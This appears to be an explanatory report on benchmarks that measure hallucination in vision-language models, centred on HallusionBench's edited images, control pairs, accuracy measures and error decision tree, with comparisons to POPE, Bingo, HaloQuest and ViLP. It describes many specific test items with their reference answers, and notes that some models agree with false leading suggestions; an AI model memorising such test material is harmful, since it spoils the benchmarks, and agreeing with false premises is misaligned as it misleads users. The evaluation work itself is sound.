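# Hand-crafted corner-case benchmarks for hallucination in vision-language models, and whether their failure patterns generalise

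## What are hallucinations and hand-crafted corner cases?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Their answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are details that the image contradicts or does not support. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Some benchmarks ask about ordinary photographs. Others, of which HallusionBench is the best known, use pictures and questions that people wrote, chose or edited because a model was likely to get them wrong.

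### The parts of a vision-language model

Most of these models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Li, Du and colleagues described this arrangement in the models of the time in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it in a later family from Alibaba.

The image encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the common design, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder cuts the image into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a vector, and then adjusts every vector based on all the others. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are pieces of text. In Qwen3-VL, the connector also merges each two-by-two block of vectors into a single "visual token".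 With 16-pixel squares, a 480 by 480 pixel image would start as 900 vectors and reach the language model as 225 visual tokens.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, notes that the image vectors then join the language model's context like any other token. The language model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the picture, the question and what it has written so far.

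Qwen3-VL's developers started with a language model that had already been trained on text. They first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, while keeping the vision encoder and language model frozen, and then trained all three parts together. A language model trained this way forms many expectations about the world before it receives its first image. Not every system is still trained in this order. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5 learned from text, images and video mixed together, though it too has a separate vision encoder.

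### How expectation can override the picture

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a desk with a monitor but no keyboard, and is asked whether there is a keyboard in the image. Monitors and keyboards usually appear together in both text and photographs, so "yes" would be a good guess for a model given only the words "desk" and "monitor". A model's language prior is what it would predict or answer from its training alone, without looking at the image. The visual tokens carry evidence against the keyboard. If the prior has more influence than this evidence on the next-token probabilities, the model hallucinates and answers "yes". *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses the missing keyboard and mouse as an example of a scene that breaks expectations in this way.

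The idea is older than today's models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that wrote one-sentence captions. One system described a picture as "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The researchers gave the caption without its last word to a language model that had no access to the picture, and its top prediction was "fork". A classifier that had only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

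Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, put a number on the prior. Their models fill a gap in a sentence, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. From the text alone a model guesses "volleyball". The score compares that guess with the correct word:

prior score = P(guess | text) / [P(guess | text) + P(correct word | text)]

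If the text alone gave "volleyball" a probability of 30% and "soccer" 10%, the score would be 0.75. Fang and colleagues then took the cases where a model kept its wrong guess after seeing the picture, and asked simpler questions about the same pictures. Google's small Gemma 3 4B was right 92.9% of the time on questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?", but only 16.1% on questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" The model had evidently picked up the evidence in the picture but still failed to rule out the expected answer. Some of that gap may come from a tendency to say yes, since "yes" was correct for the soccer question and "no" for the volleyball one. That tendency is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the same model got 59.8% of the volleyball-type questions right in cases where the picture did correct its guess.

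Newer and larger models have the problem too. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. It tests 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count for that animal or object. They gave the usual count more often when a part was missing (64 to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36%), which fits the case of the absent keyboard.

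One of their checks suggests that "language prior" is a slightly misleading name. When they replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results barely changed, because recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to trigger the model's expectation.

Models don't always favour prior knowledge over the image. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object in the picture was, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour such an object usually is, with the picture still in view, they were right only 17.7 to 55.7% of the time, because they tended to give the colour in the picture. These results may differ from CounterCount's because colour covers the whole object, whereas counting requires attention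 to one part of it. A model that misses a fifth leg may still identify the colour of a blue strawberry, so failures on one kind of trick picture are not enough to infer a general blindness to images.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support. The definition concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether it is complete. For a photo of a desk, a caption that omits the monitor is poor but not a hallucination, while one that adds a keyboard that isn't there is a hallucination. Claims that can't be checked against the image, such as what the desk's owner does for a living, also count as hallucinations, but expressions of doubt ("it looks like") do not.

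Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also includes answers that conflict with established knowledge about the world, such as taking the pyramid at the Louvre for an Egyptian one. In trick pictures, world knowledge can conflict with the image. If a picture has been altered to show a rabbit with four ears, the answer "two" is wrong about the picture, even though rabbits do have two ears. This report uses the image as the standard.

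Four kinds of error come up again and again:

- **Objects:** the answer mentions something that is not there, such as the keyboard.
- **Attributes:** the object is there but has the wrong properties, as when a model calls a blue dress red.
- **Relations:** the objects are right but the connection between them is wrong, for instance a lamp to the left of the monitor that the answer places on the right.
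- **Text in the image:** the model misreads a sign, a label or a figure in a chart.

The boundaries between types of hallucination vary from paper to paper. If a picture shows one car and the model reports two, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as an attribute error, Chen and colleagues class it as an object error, and Mickus and colleagues give miscounting its own label. Error rates by type are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks. *HALP* (2026) reports average rates across eight models of 11.92% for attributes, 7.94% for objects and 6.06% for relations, but such figures depend as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the models.

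### Yes/no questions and free-form answers

Each item in a benchmark consists of an image, a question and a reference answer that the scorer treats as correct. Yes/no questions are easy to score because a program only has to compare one word with the reference, but a model can answer them correctly without using the image. Some models have a yes bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question, and others tend to answer "no". In one of the tests Li and colleagues ran, an early model named MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question and scored 50%, because half the correct answers were "yes". Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions for this reason and used multiple choice and sentence completion.

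Free-form answers, such as captions, leave a model room to invent things that nobody asked about, and they are harder to grade. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, a measure whose basic version divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of all objects mentioned in the captions. A program finds these objects by matching the words of each caption against a list of 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. The score depends on how the request is worded. When Li and colleagues asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 18.8% in the longer answers it gave when asked for "a brief description". In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined several benchmarks and found that, in general, fixed answer formats invite response bias, while automatic grades for free-form answers agree less well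 with human judges.

Li and colleagues checked whether two models' yes/no answers matched the objects they mentioned unprompted in captions. None of the 1,303 objects whose presence InstructBLIP denied appeared in its captions, and it said "yes" to all 664 objects that its captions mentioned. MiniGPT-4 was less consistent, saying "yes" to 961 of the 1,034 objects in its captions. These results are reassuring, but Li and colleagues chose these two models because their answers were fairly balanced between yes and no, so the check offers no reassurance about a model that says yes to everything.

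### Where the test items come from

A benchmark takes the least work to build when it uses ordinary photographs that people have already annotated. The standard example is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contains. For every photograph, a program fills in the template "Is there a … in the image?" three times with an object that is present and three times with one that is absent.

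POPE has three versions, which differ only in how the program picks the absent objects. The random version picks them by chance, so it might ask whether there is a giraffe in the photograph of the desk. The popular version picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection. The adversarial version picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, so for a desk with a monitor it could well ask about a keyboard. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial version. The questions about objects that are present are the same in all three versions, so the decline comes from false claims that absent objects are there. This is good evidence that priors shape errors on ordinary pictures.

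The annotations also contain mistakes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" reference answers were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. For example, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and, in other photographs, missed people in the background. *RePOPE* also found that many models now answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

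A second source is people who make the cases themselves. They can write a question with a false assumption, choose a confusing picture, or erase the keyboard from a photograph. HallusionBench is an example, with questions written by hand by experts. This approach lets the makers control exactly what conflicts with what, but it takes considerable labour.

The remaining source is a program that generates both the picture and the question. AutoHallusion, by Wu and colleagues, probes a model to find objects that it strongly expects or does not expect in a scene. It then inserts or removes an object to defy that expectation and asks the model about the edited image. The reference answer is based on the edit, so a faulty edit makes the answer wrong, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

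### Corner cases and degrees of hand-crafting

A corner case is an unusual input that someone chose because it is likely to make a model fail, such as a picture of a five-legged dog. POPE's adversarial questions fit only part of this definition, because they are likely to cause failure but are about everyday photographs.

In a hand-crafted benchmark, people individually wrote, chose or edited the questions, the images or both. Benchmarks are hand-crafted to different degrees. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) compares several and describes HallusionBench as "manual" and its own benchmark as "semi-automated". For its animal pictures, a language model proposed 100 well-known animals, an image generator drew each one and added a leg, and people discarded the failures, which left 91. CounterCount's pictures also came from a generator, but people verified every pair by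 hand, and the questions were filled in from templates. Wu and colleagues apply "hand-crafted" even to examples from annotated collections such as COCO. That definition is too broad to be useful, because it would include POPE, whose questions nobody wrote one by one.

Although several of them had worked on HallusionBench, Wu and colleagues objected that failures on hand-crafted corner cases "may not generalize well". Their objection raises the question of whether a model that fails on such cases also fails on altered versions of them, and whether the same pattern appears in other models and on ordinary images. The answer determines whether a low score reveals a general weakness or only that someone found a picture that fools the model.

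## How does HallusionBench work?

HallusionBench consists of 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images. A team at the University of Maryland chose or edited every image and wrote every question by hand. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats a question with different visual inputs, for example once with no picture and once with a map of the United States on which two states have swapped places. If a model gives the same answer when the correct answer has changed, it probably isn't reading the answer off the map.

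### The images, edits and questions

Of the 346 images, 165 are originals from the internet and 181 are edited versions. The topics include food, sport, geography, geometry, cartoons and well-known optical illusions. The formats include charts, tables, maps, posters, logos and short sequences of video frames.

The editors flipped images, reversed the order of frames, masked parts of a picture, and changed characters, objects and colours. Many of the edits are small. They changed a printed value of π from 3.1415 to 3.1615. In a picture of the monk Xuanzang with his three disciples, from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, they replaced one disciple with a girl. In several classic illusions with two lines of equal length, they made one line longer.

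HallusionBench asks two kinds of questions. A visual-dependent question has no definite answer without the image, such as whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one. A visual-supplement question is one a model could answer from memory, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and the image adds to or contradicts what the model knows. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Guan and colleagues pair visual-dependent questions with the original image and edited versions of it. They pair visual-supplement questions with the same images and also ask them without an image.

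| Kind of question | No image | Original image | Edited image | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual-dependent | – | 277 | 314 | 591 |
| Visual-supplement | 178 | 170 | 190 | 538 |
| All | 178 | 447 | 504 | 1,129 |

The largest visual-dependent groups are frame sequences (170 questions) and classic illusions (144). Among the visual-supplement questions, charts (206) and tables (155) outnumber maps (96) and images of text (81).

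Guan and colleagues also count 455 control pairs. A control pair is the same question asked with two different visual inputs. The count seems to be the number of distinct questions, because it is the sum of the 277 visual-dependent questions on original images and the 178 visual-supplement questions without an image. A model answers each distinct question about 2.5 times on average, so some of the "pairs" must be groups of three or more.

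### The case for control pairs

One of the classic illusions shows two yellow lines of equal length in a setting that makes them look unequal. GPT-4V, the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, correctly answered that the lines were the same length and added that this was an optical illusion. When the researchers lengthened the bottom line, GPT-4V still answered that the lines were the same length and again called the image an illusion.

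Something similar happened with the Hermann grid, a pattern in which people see nonexistent grey spots at the crossings of white lines. GPT-4V correctly answered that the original had no spots. It gave the same answer after the editors drew real grey spots at the crossings, with the explanation that people often perceive ghostly blobs in this illusion.

Guan and colleagues argue that a second answer of this kind gives more information than any single question can. It shows whether the answer changes with the image, and helps to show whether the model had memorised the answer or had perhaps been trained on the picture. As in a controlled experiment, the two pictures are alike in almost everything except the edit, so the edit is the only good reason for the answer to change.

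The questions without an image provide a different control. When asked without a picture whether Hong Kong was the leading importer of gold, silverware and jewellery in 2018, GPT-4V replied that one would have to consult trade statistics. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, replied that Hong Kong was first, with imports of $157.4 billion. The correct answer was Switzerland. LLaVA-1.5 had not seen the chart, so misreading it cannot explain the error. When GPT-4V was given the chart, it also answered that Hong Kong was first, probably because it misread the chart.

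This is a strong argument for using pairs to detect that an answer does not depend on the picture, but pairs are less useful for finding out why. A model might repeat its answer about the yellow lines because it detected the change but relied on memorised information, or because it failed to detect the change.

The control also depends on each question making clear whether it is about the picture or the world. One question asks whether China has the largest population, followed by India and then the USA, and comes with an edited chart in which the UK is the largest country. The reference answer is "no", but the question doesn't say "according to the chart", so a model that reasonably answered about the real world would be marked wrong. This ambiguity doesn't explain GPT-4V's error, because its response explicitly attributed the wrong answer to the chart. Reference answers about the world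 can also go out of date. For the version of this question without a chart, the reference answer is "yes", which stopped being true when India overtook China in 2023.

### The three accuracies

Models often answer in whole sentences, so Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the picture, and it returned "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". An unclear answer counts as wrong if the tested model was given a picture. Without a picture it counts as right, because the researchers wanted to test for hallucination, not breadth of knowledge. GPT-4's verdicts varied a little from run to run, so the researchers had it grade every answer three times and averaged the scores.

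They then calculated three accuracies from the same grades:

accuracy per question (aAcc) = correct answers / all answers

accuracy per figure (fAcc) = images with every question answered correctly / all images

accuracy per question pair (qAcc) = questions answered correctly in every version / all distinct questions

In the orange-circle example, the two circles are the same size in the original picture, and the right one is larger in the edited picture. The same three questions apply to both pictures: is the right circle the same size as the left one, is it larger, and is it smaller? One hypothetical model recognises the illusion and always answers that the circles are equal, while another answers "no" to every question.

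| Is the right circle…? | Image | Correct answer | "Always equal" model | "Always no" model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same size | original | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| the same size | edited | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| larger | original | no | no (right) | no (right) |
| larger | edited | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| smaller | original | no | no (right) | no (right) |
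| smaller | edited | no | no (right) | no (right) |

Both models get four of the six answers right, so their accuracy per question is 67%. The "always equal" model gets every answer right on the original image but not on the edited one, so its figure accuracy is 50%. The "always no" model makes a mistake on each image, so its figure accuracy is 0%. Both have a pair accuracy of 33%, because the only one of the three questions they get right on both images is whether the right circle is smaller.

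Neither model's answers change with the picture, yet both score fairly well per question. Their pair accuracy is much lower, but it stays above zero because the edit doesn't change the correct answer to the "smaller" question. A pair can only reveal that a model ignores the edit if the edit changes the correct answer. In the actual test, GPT-4V behaved like the first imaginary model on the one question for which Guan and colleagues show its answers, answering that the circles were the same size in both pictures.

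### Measuring yes bias and consistency

Guan and colleagues use two measures to detect a yes bias or its opposite:

yes difference = (number of "yes" answers − number of questions whose correct answer is "yes") / number of questions

false positive ratio = wrong answers that were "yes" / all wrong answers

A yes difference near 0 is best, and the researchers consider a false positive ratio near 0.5 best. In the circle example, the "always no" model has a yes difference of (0 − 2)/6 = −0.33 and a false positive ratio of 0, so both measures reveal its bias. The "always equal" model answers "yes" twice, "yes" is the correct answer twice, and one of the model's two errors is a "yes". It therefore gets the ideal values of 0 and 0.5, even though it ignored the edit.

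Models differed considerably on these measures. LLaVA-1.5 had a yes difference of 0.26 and a false positive ratio of 0.75 under GPT-4's grading, which is a clear yes bias. InstructBLIP leaned towards no, with −0.13 and 0.38. Google's Gemini Pro Vision was almost perfectly balanced, at −0.02 and 0.48, but it got only 7.69% of question pairs right. Balance is worth checking first, but it is a poor guide to accuracy.

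The researchers also included a baseline of random answers, which had a yes difference of 0.08 and a false positive ratio of 0.57. Random answers should be "yes" about half the time, so these figures suggest that "yes" is the correct answer to only about 42% of the questions. An unbiased guesser should therefore have a false positive ratio of nearly 0.6 instead of 0.5. A model that always answered "no" would get about 58% of the questions right, a higher score than 14 of the 15 models got in the original test.

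The researchers' last check before diagnosing errors is for consistency. For each image, they record whether a model got all, some or none of the questions right, and label it correct, inconsistent or wrong on that image. When people graded GPT-4V's answers, it was correct on 44.22% of images, inconsistent on 32.66% and wrong on 23.12%. The label "inconsistent" is misleading, though. On the edited circles, the "always equal" model answers that the right circle is the same size, not larger and not smaller. These answers are consistent with each other, but only one is right, so the image counts as inconsistent.

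### The decision tree for errors

Guan and colleagues divide errors into two main types. They call an error a language hallucination if they attribute it to the language prior, and a "visual illusion" if they attribute it to misreading the image, even when the picture is not an optical illusion. The second type is called a visual illusion error here to avoid confusion with classic optical illusions. A third label, mixed, covers cases that seem to involve both.

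A decision tree assigns the labels by comparing a model's two answers to the same question. The first is a baseline, which the model gives with the original image for visual-dependent questions and with no image for visual-supplement questions. The model gives the second with another version of the visual input, usually an edited image.

For visual-dependent questions, the rules are:

- If the baseline answer is wrong or unclear, the failure is a visual illusion error.
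- If the baseline answer is right and the model then gives the same answer to the edited image, where it is wrong, the failure is a language hallucination.
- If the baseline answer is right and the model gives a different wrong answer, or an unclear one, to the edited image, the failure is a visual illusion error.

For visual-supplement questions, the baseline tests the model's memory, so the rules change:

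- If the baseline answer is wrong, the failure is a language hallucination when the picture then leads the model to the right answer, or when the model repeats its wrong answer. If it gives a different wrong answer with the picture, the failure is mixed.
- If the baseline answer is right or unclear and the model then fails with the picture, the failure is a visual illusion error. There is one exception. If the baseline was right, the picture is an edited one and the model simply repeats its baseline answer, the failure is a language hallucination.

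For example, one edited map comes with the question of whether Delaware is farther north than Arizona, Oklahoma and North Carolina. In reality it is, but the editors swapped Delaware and Arizona on the map, so the correct answer according to the map is "no".

Without a map, GPT-4V correctly answered that Delaware was the farthest north. With the edited map, it gave the same answer, which was now wrong. The decision tree classifies this error as language hallucination because the question is visual-supplement, the baseline answer was right, and the answer did not change with the edited map. On this diagnosis, GPT-4V relied on geography learned in training instead of the map.

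LLaVA-1.5 took a different path through the tree. Without a map, it wrongly answered that North Carolina was the farthest north. With the edited map, it gave a different wrong answer, Delaware, so the tree labels the failure as mixed. Guan and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-1.5 had poor knowledge of the states' locations and also misread the map.

The tree depends heavily on what counts as "the same answer". In another example, the editors changed a table of 2008 Olympic results, cutting China's gold medals from 51 to 23. Without the table, GPT-4V answered "yes" when asked whether China had won the most gold medals, followed by the USA and Russia. With the table, it gave no plain "yes" or "no". It misread the numbers, credited China with the 36 gold medals in the United States row, and ranked China first, Russia second and the United States third. The researchers counted this as a different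 wrong answer and labelled the failure a visual illusion error.

That comparison is only possible if the model explains its answer. Suppose a model may only answer "yes" or "no", and is right about the original image but wrong about the edited one. If the edit reversed the correct answer, the model must have given the same answer both times, and the tree will attribute the error to the language prior. If the edit left the correct answer unchanged, the model must have changed its answer, and the tree will attribute the error to its reading of the image. The label would therefore depend entirely on which question was paired with which edit.

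Visual illusion error is also something of a default category. In a classic illusion, a vertical line looks longer than an equally long horizontal one, and the editors made one picture in which the vertical line really was longer. GPT-4V gave no definite answer, responding that people often use this type of image to demonstrate the illusion. That response seems to come from what it remembered about the illusion, but the decision tree labels an unclear answer to an edited image as visual illusion error. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the tree can detect only this type of error here, and that reading the response reveals more. The labels are best taken as descriptions of how answers change, and separate experiments are needed to establish whether they identify the true cause.

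### The original results

Guan and colleagues tested 15 models, all of which are now obsolete. These are some of the results, in per cent, with GPT-4 as the grader unless the table states otherwise:

| Model | Per question pair | Per figure | Per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V (graded by people) | 31.42 | 44.22 | 67.58 |
| GPT-4V | 28.79 | 39.88 | 65.28 |
| Claude 3 | 21.76 | 28.61 | 56.86 |
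| Random answers | 15.60 | 18.21 | 45.96 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 15.16 | 20.52 | 48.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.55 | 24.86 | 46.94 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.69 | 8.67 | 36.85 |

GPT-4V came first on all three measures, but even under human grading it got fewer than a third of the question pairs right. Guan and colleagues state in their abstract that every other model scored below 16% on pairs, but in their own results Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 21.76%. They probably wrote this before adding Claude 3, which came out in 2024. They also write that BLIP2-T5 and another open model, mPLUG-Owl-v2, beat random answers on pairs, but both did worse, scoring 15.16% and 13.85%. In total, 13 of the 15 models did worse than random answers on this measure.

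The random baseline looks too low. Random guessing should get about 50% of yes/no questions right, not 45.96%. If each distinct question has two or three versions, guessing should get about 19% of the pairs right, not 15.60%. GPT-4V and Claude 3 would still be the only models above a corrected baseline.

When an edit reverses the correct answer, guessing by coin flip gets both versions right a quarter of the time, while a model that repeats its answer never does. A model that recognises things in pictures can therefore still score below chance on such pairs. Scores this low suggest that the model's answers don't respond to the edits, but they don't mean that it saw nothing at all.

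The comparison between easy and hard questions supports the same conclusion. Under human grading, GPT-4V correctly answered 79.56% of the "easy" questions but only 38.37% of the "hard" ones, which Guan and colleagues define as questions about edited images. The exact gap deserves some caution because the two groups can't together make up the whole benchmark. Random answers scored about 39% on both groups but 46% overall, and it is unclear which questions the groups leave out.

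Guan and colleagues built the benchmark to investigate what they call a "potent language bias". Yet under human grading, their decision tree labelled 46.17% of GPT-4V's 366 wrong answers as visual illusion errors (about 169), 31.97% as mixed (about 117) and 21.86% as language hallucinations (about 80). This is surely partly because so many branches of the tree end in visual illusion error. Still, the results hardly support the idea that the language prior alone causes most failures on these pictures.

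The split also varied a lot between models. For Claude 3, 59.14% of errors were visual illusion errors and 19.10% were language hallucinations. For BLIP2-T5, the shares were nearly equal, at 40.44% and 41.64%. For Qwen-VL, an early model from Alibaba, they were 88.06% and 0.87%. If the labels are even roughly valid, one model's pattern of failure on these pictures did not reliably predict another's, even on the same questions.

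### Scores in 2026

The best recent scores are around 70%, but it is often unclear what they are percentages of. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement listed HallusionBench scores for six models:

| Model | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 71.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 66.7 |
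| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 64.1 |

Alibaba Cloud doesn't specify whether these are accuracies per question, per figure or per pair, or an average. Under human grading, the same set of GPT-4V answers scored 67.58% per question, 44.22% per figure and 31.42% per pair, an average of 47.7%. The best model in the table, at 71.4, is therefore only about four points ahead of GPT-4V in 2023 if its score is an accuracy per question, but about 24 points ahead if it is an average of all three. Comparing 71.4 with GPT-4V's well-known 31.42% would suggest a gain of 40 points, which would be justified only if both were pair accuracies.

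The model card for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a score of 69.3, again without naming the measure. That is higher than the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in the February table, although both do much better than Qwen3.5-9B on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. HallusionBench may measure something that general ability doesn't guarantee, or Alibaba's training may happen to suit it. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but they suggest that a difference of a few points on this benchmark is not a good basis for ranking models overall.

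Public leaderboards don't clear this up. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Hallusion Bench* leaderboard listed Qwen3.5-27B first with 70.0%, without naming the measure. All 16 entries were Alibaba models with scores reported by Alibaba, but the 71.4 from the company's announcement was missing.

Testing software is more explicit, but it runs a slightly different test from the original. According to its *HallusionBench* entry, the evaluation program EvalScope reports all three accuracies separately. By default it uses only the 951 questions that come with an image, and it tells the model to answer "yes" or "no" without an explanation. Leaving out the other 178 questions removes the baseline for every visual-supplement question, so the decision tree no longer works for them. It also makes pair accuracy easier to achieve, since a model has to get fewer versions of each question right. Without explanations,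 readers can't tell whether two identical answers rest on different reasons.

Papers from 2026 also vary in how they report results. *ESC* (2026), which tests a way of getting models to correct themselves, follows the original most closely. It reports the three accuracies separately but uses OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the grader. *DreamRealm* (2026), a November paper on making models more trustworthy, reports only the accuracies per question and per figure. It omits pair accuracy, the only measure that directly requires a model to be right both before and after an edit.

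No model in these reports has come close to a perfect score on any measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HallusionBench* page, which collects 253 models' answers to the 951 questions with images, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning that it can still be used to tell models apart.

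## What other benchmarks use hand-written cases?

For five other benchmarks, as for HallusionBench, people wrote, chose or checked cases that they expected models to get wrong. The five differ in whether anyone tried the cases on a model first. If researchers keep the cases that a model fails, that model's low score results partly from how they chose the cases.

### Cases collected from one model's failures

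Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*, introduced Bingo, which has 370 questions about 308 images. They built it around 190 cases in which GPT-4V failed and added, for comparison, 131 in which it succeeded.

Some of the pictures contradict well-known facts. In one, the researchers replaced Little Red Riding Hood with a boy and asked GPT-4V to describe the picture and say whether the character was a boy or a girl. GPT-4V replied that this was probably Little Red Riding Hood, "traditionally portrayed as a girl", and mentioned "her outfit". Human annotators marked every answer right or wrong.

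GPT-4V got 90.6% of the ordinary pictures in this group right and 9.4% of the altered ones. The group has 64 images, and the percentages are consistent with 32 of each kind, so GPT-4V probably got only three altered pictures right. Cui and colleagues attributed 27 of the 29 errors (93.1%) to GPT-4V's knowledge of the usual facts.

The 9.4% doesn't measure how often GPT-4V fails on altered pictures in general, because the researchers chose the benchmark's pictures partly based on its failures. LLaVA-1.5 scored much lower than GPT-4V on the ordinary pictures (37.5%) but slightly higher on the altered ones (12.5%). The gap on the altered pictures is only one picture, but it is what we'd expect if the selection put GPT-4V at a particular disadvantage. Selection can't fully explain the low scores, though, since LLaVA-1.5 and Google's Bard (18.8%) also did badly on the altered pictures, which weren't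 chosen based on their failures.

Most of Bingo is about other problems. It includes images from different parts of the world, text in several languages, and sets of similar pictures joined into one image. GPT-4V answered correctly for 95.2% of the Western images but only about a quarter of the others. For example, it recognised Milan Cathedral but misnamed Notre-Dame d'Afrique, a church in Algiers. This mistake shows a gap in knowledge about an ordinary photograph and has little to do with trick pictures.

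Another 66 questions are leading, such as "The squares A and B in the picture are not the same color, right?" GPT-4V scored 96.2% when the suggestion was true and 12.1% when it was false. A model that agreed with everything would score 100% on the true suggestions and 0% on the false ones, so these questions mainly measure how readily a model agrees.

### Cases made harder for models in general

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues) used several models to make its questions harder. It drew on photographs from a public collection and AI-generated images from online galleries. People kept the pictures that were unusual but still understandable, such as a dog wearing newspaper as a cape.

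Crowdworkers then wrote two questions for each picture, one that could not be answered from the picture and one about a subtle detail. Language models wrote more questions from statements about the pictures that people had marked true or false. Next, strong models answered the questions, and experienced annotators read the answers and either dropped questions that seemed too easy or rewrote them to be harder.

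The result is 7,748 questions, of which 608 are for testing and the rest for training. The test questions fall into three groups:

- **False premise (304):** for example, whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he isn't wearing any.
- **Visually challenging (183):** for example, whether a man is sitting on a stool or a chair.
- **Insufficient context (121):** for example, how many wheels are on the back of a camper when the back is out of view.

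Models give free-form answers, and Google's Gemini compares the main point of each answer with the reference. Its verdicts agreed with human graders' 95.3% of the time. Under human grading, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.1% and GPT-4o 68.1%, while the best open model, BEiT-3, scored 35.9%. The researchers tested the Gemini and GPT models only on images without people, so the comparison with open models is not exact. With Gemini as the grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o grew from 8 points to almost 15. The increase could be chance, but it's a good reason to prefer the human grades when comparing these two models.

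The groups also produced very different results. LLaVA got 30.6% of the visually challenging questions right but only 2.3% of those with a false premise. GPT-4 did better on the false-premise questions (64.7%) than on the visually challenging ones (46.9%). An overall HaloQuest score therefore depends a lot on how many questions of each type the benchmark includes.

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark that focuses on stereotyped answers. Each of its 300 questions comes with three pictures, one that fits the stereotype and two that contradict it, for a total of 900 cases. A typical question begins with a fact that hints at the stereotyped answer. In one example, the fact is that pictures usually show a round moon, and the question is what shape the moon is in this picture. One of the three pictures shows an octagonal moon.

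Luo and colleagues set out what they wanted from each case in terms of probabilities:

- P(stereotyped answer | question) is high
- P(correct answer | question) is low
- P(correct answer | question, picture) is high
- P(stereotyped answer | question, picture) is low

Here the "correct answer" is the one that a stereotype-breaking picture supports. The researchers used these conditions as guidelines and judged them by what people would expect. People wrote most of the questions and answers, and corrected or rejected others that language models proposed. GPT-4 wrote descriptions for image generators, and people picked the best results, sometimes from hundreds of attempts. The researchers also checked that the cases were easy for people and difficult for models.

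In a direct test of the language prior, GPT-4o answered the questions without any pictures. It gave the stereotyped answer 92.33% of the time and never gave the correct answer for a stereotype-breaking picture. With the pictures, it got 66.17% of those cases right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models, with 70%, and people scored 98.33%.

The hints did not have the effect the researchers expected. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's score on the stereotype-breaking pictures to 56%, perhaps because the hints had made the question clearer. It raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 35.33% to 41.5%, so the hints had misled the weaker model.

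Answers must be a single word, which a program compares with a list of accepted synonyms and plurals. This avoids using a language model as grader, but it penalises models that don't follow the format. Cambrian-1-8B scored 8.67% with the hints. When the researchers read its answers, they found that many were right but too long, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 47.92%. About 39 of the 91 points it had lost were therefore due to the answer format rather than hallucination.

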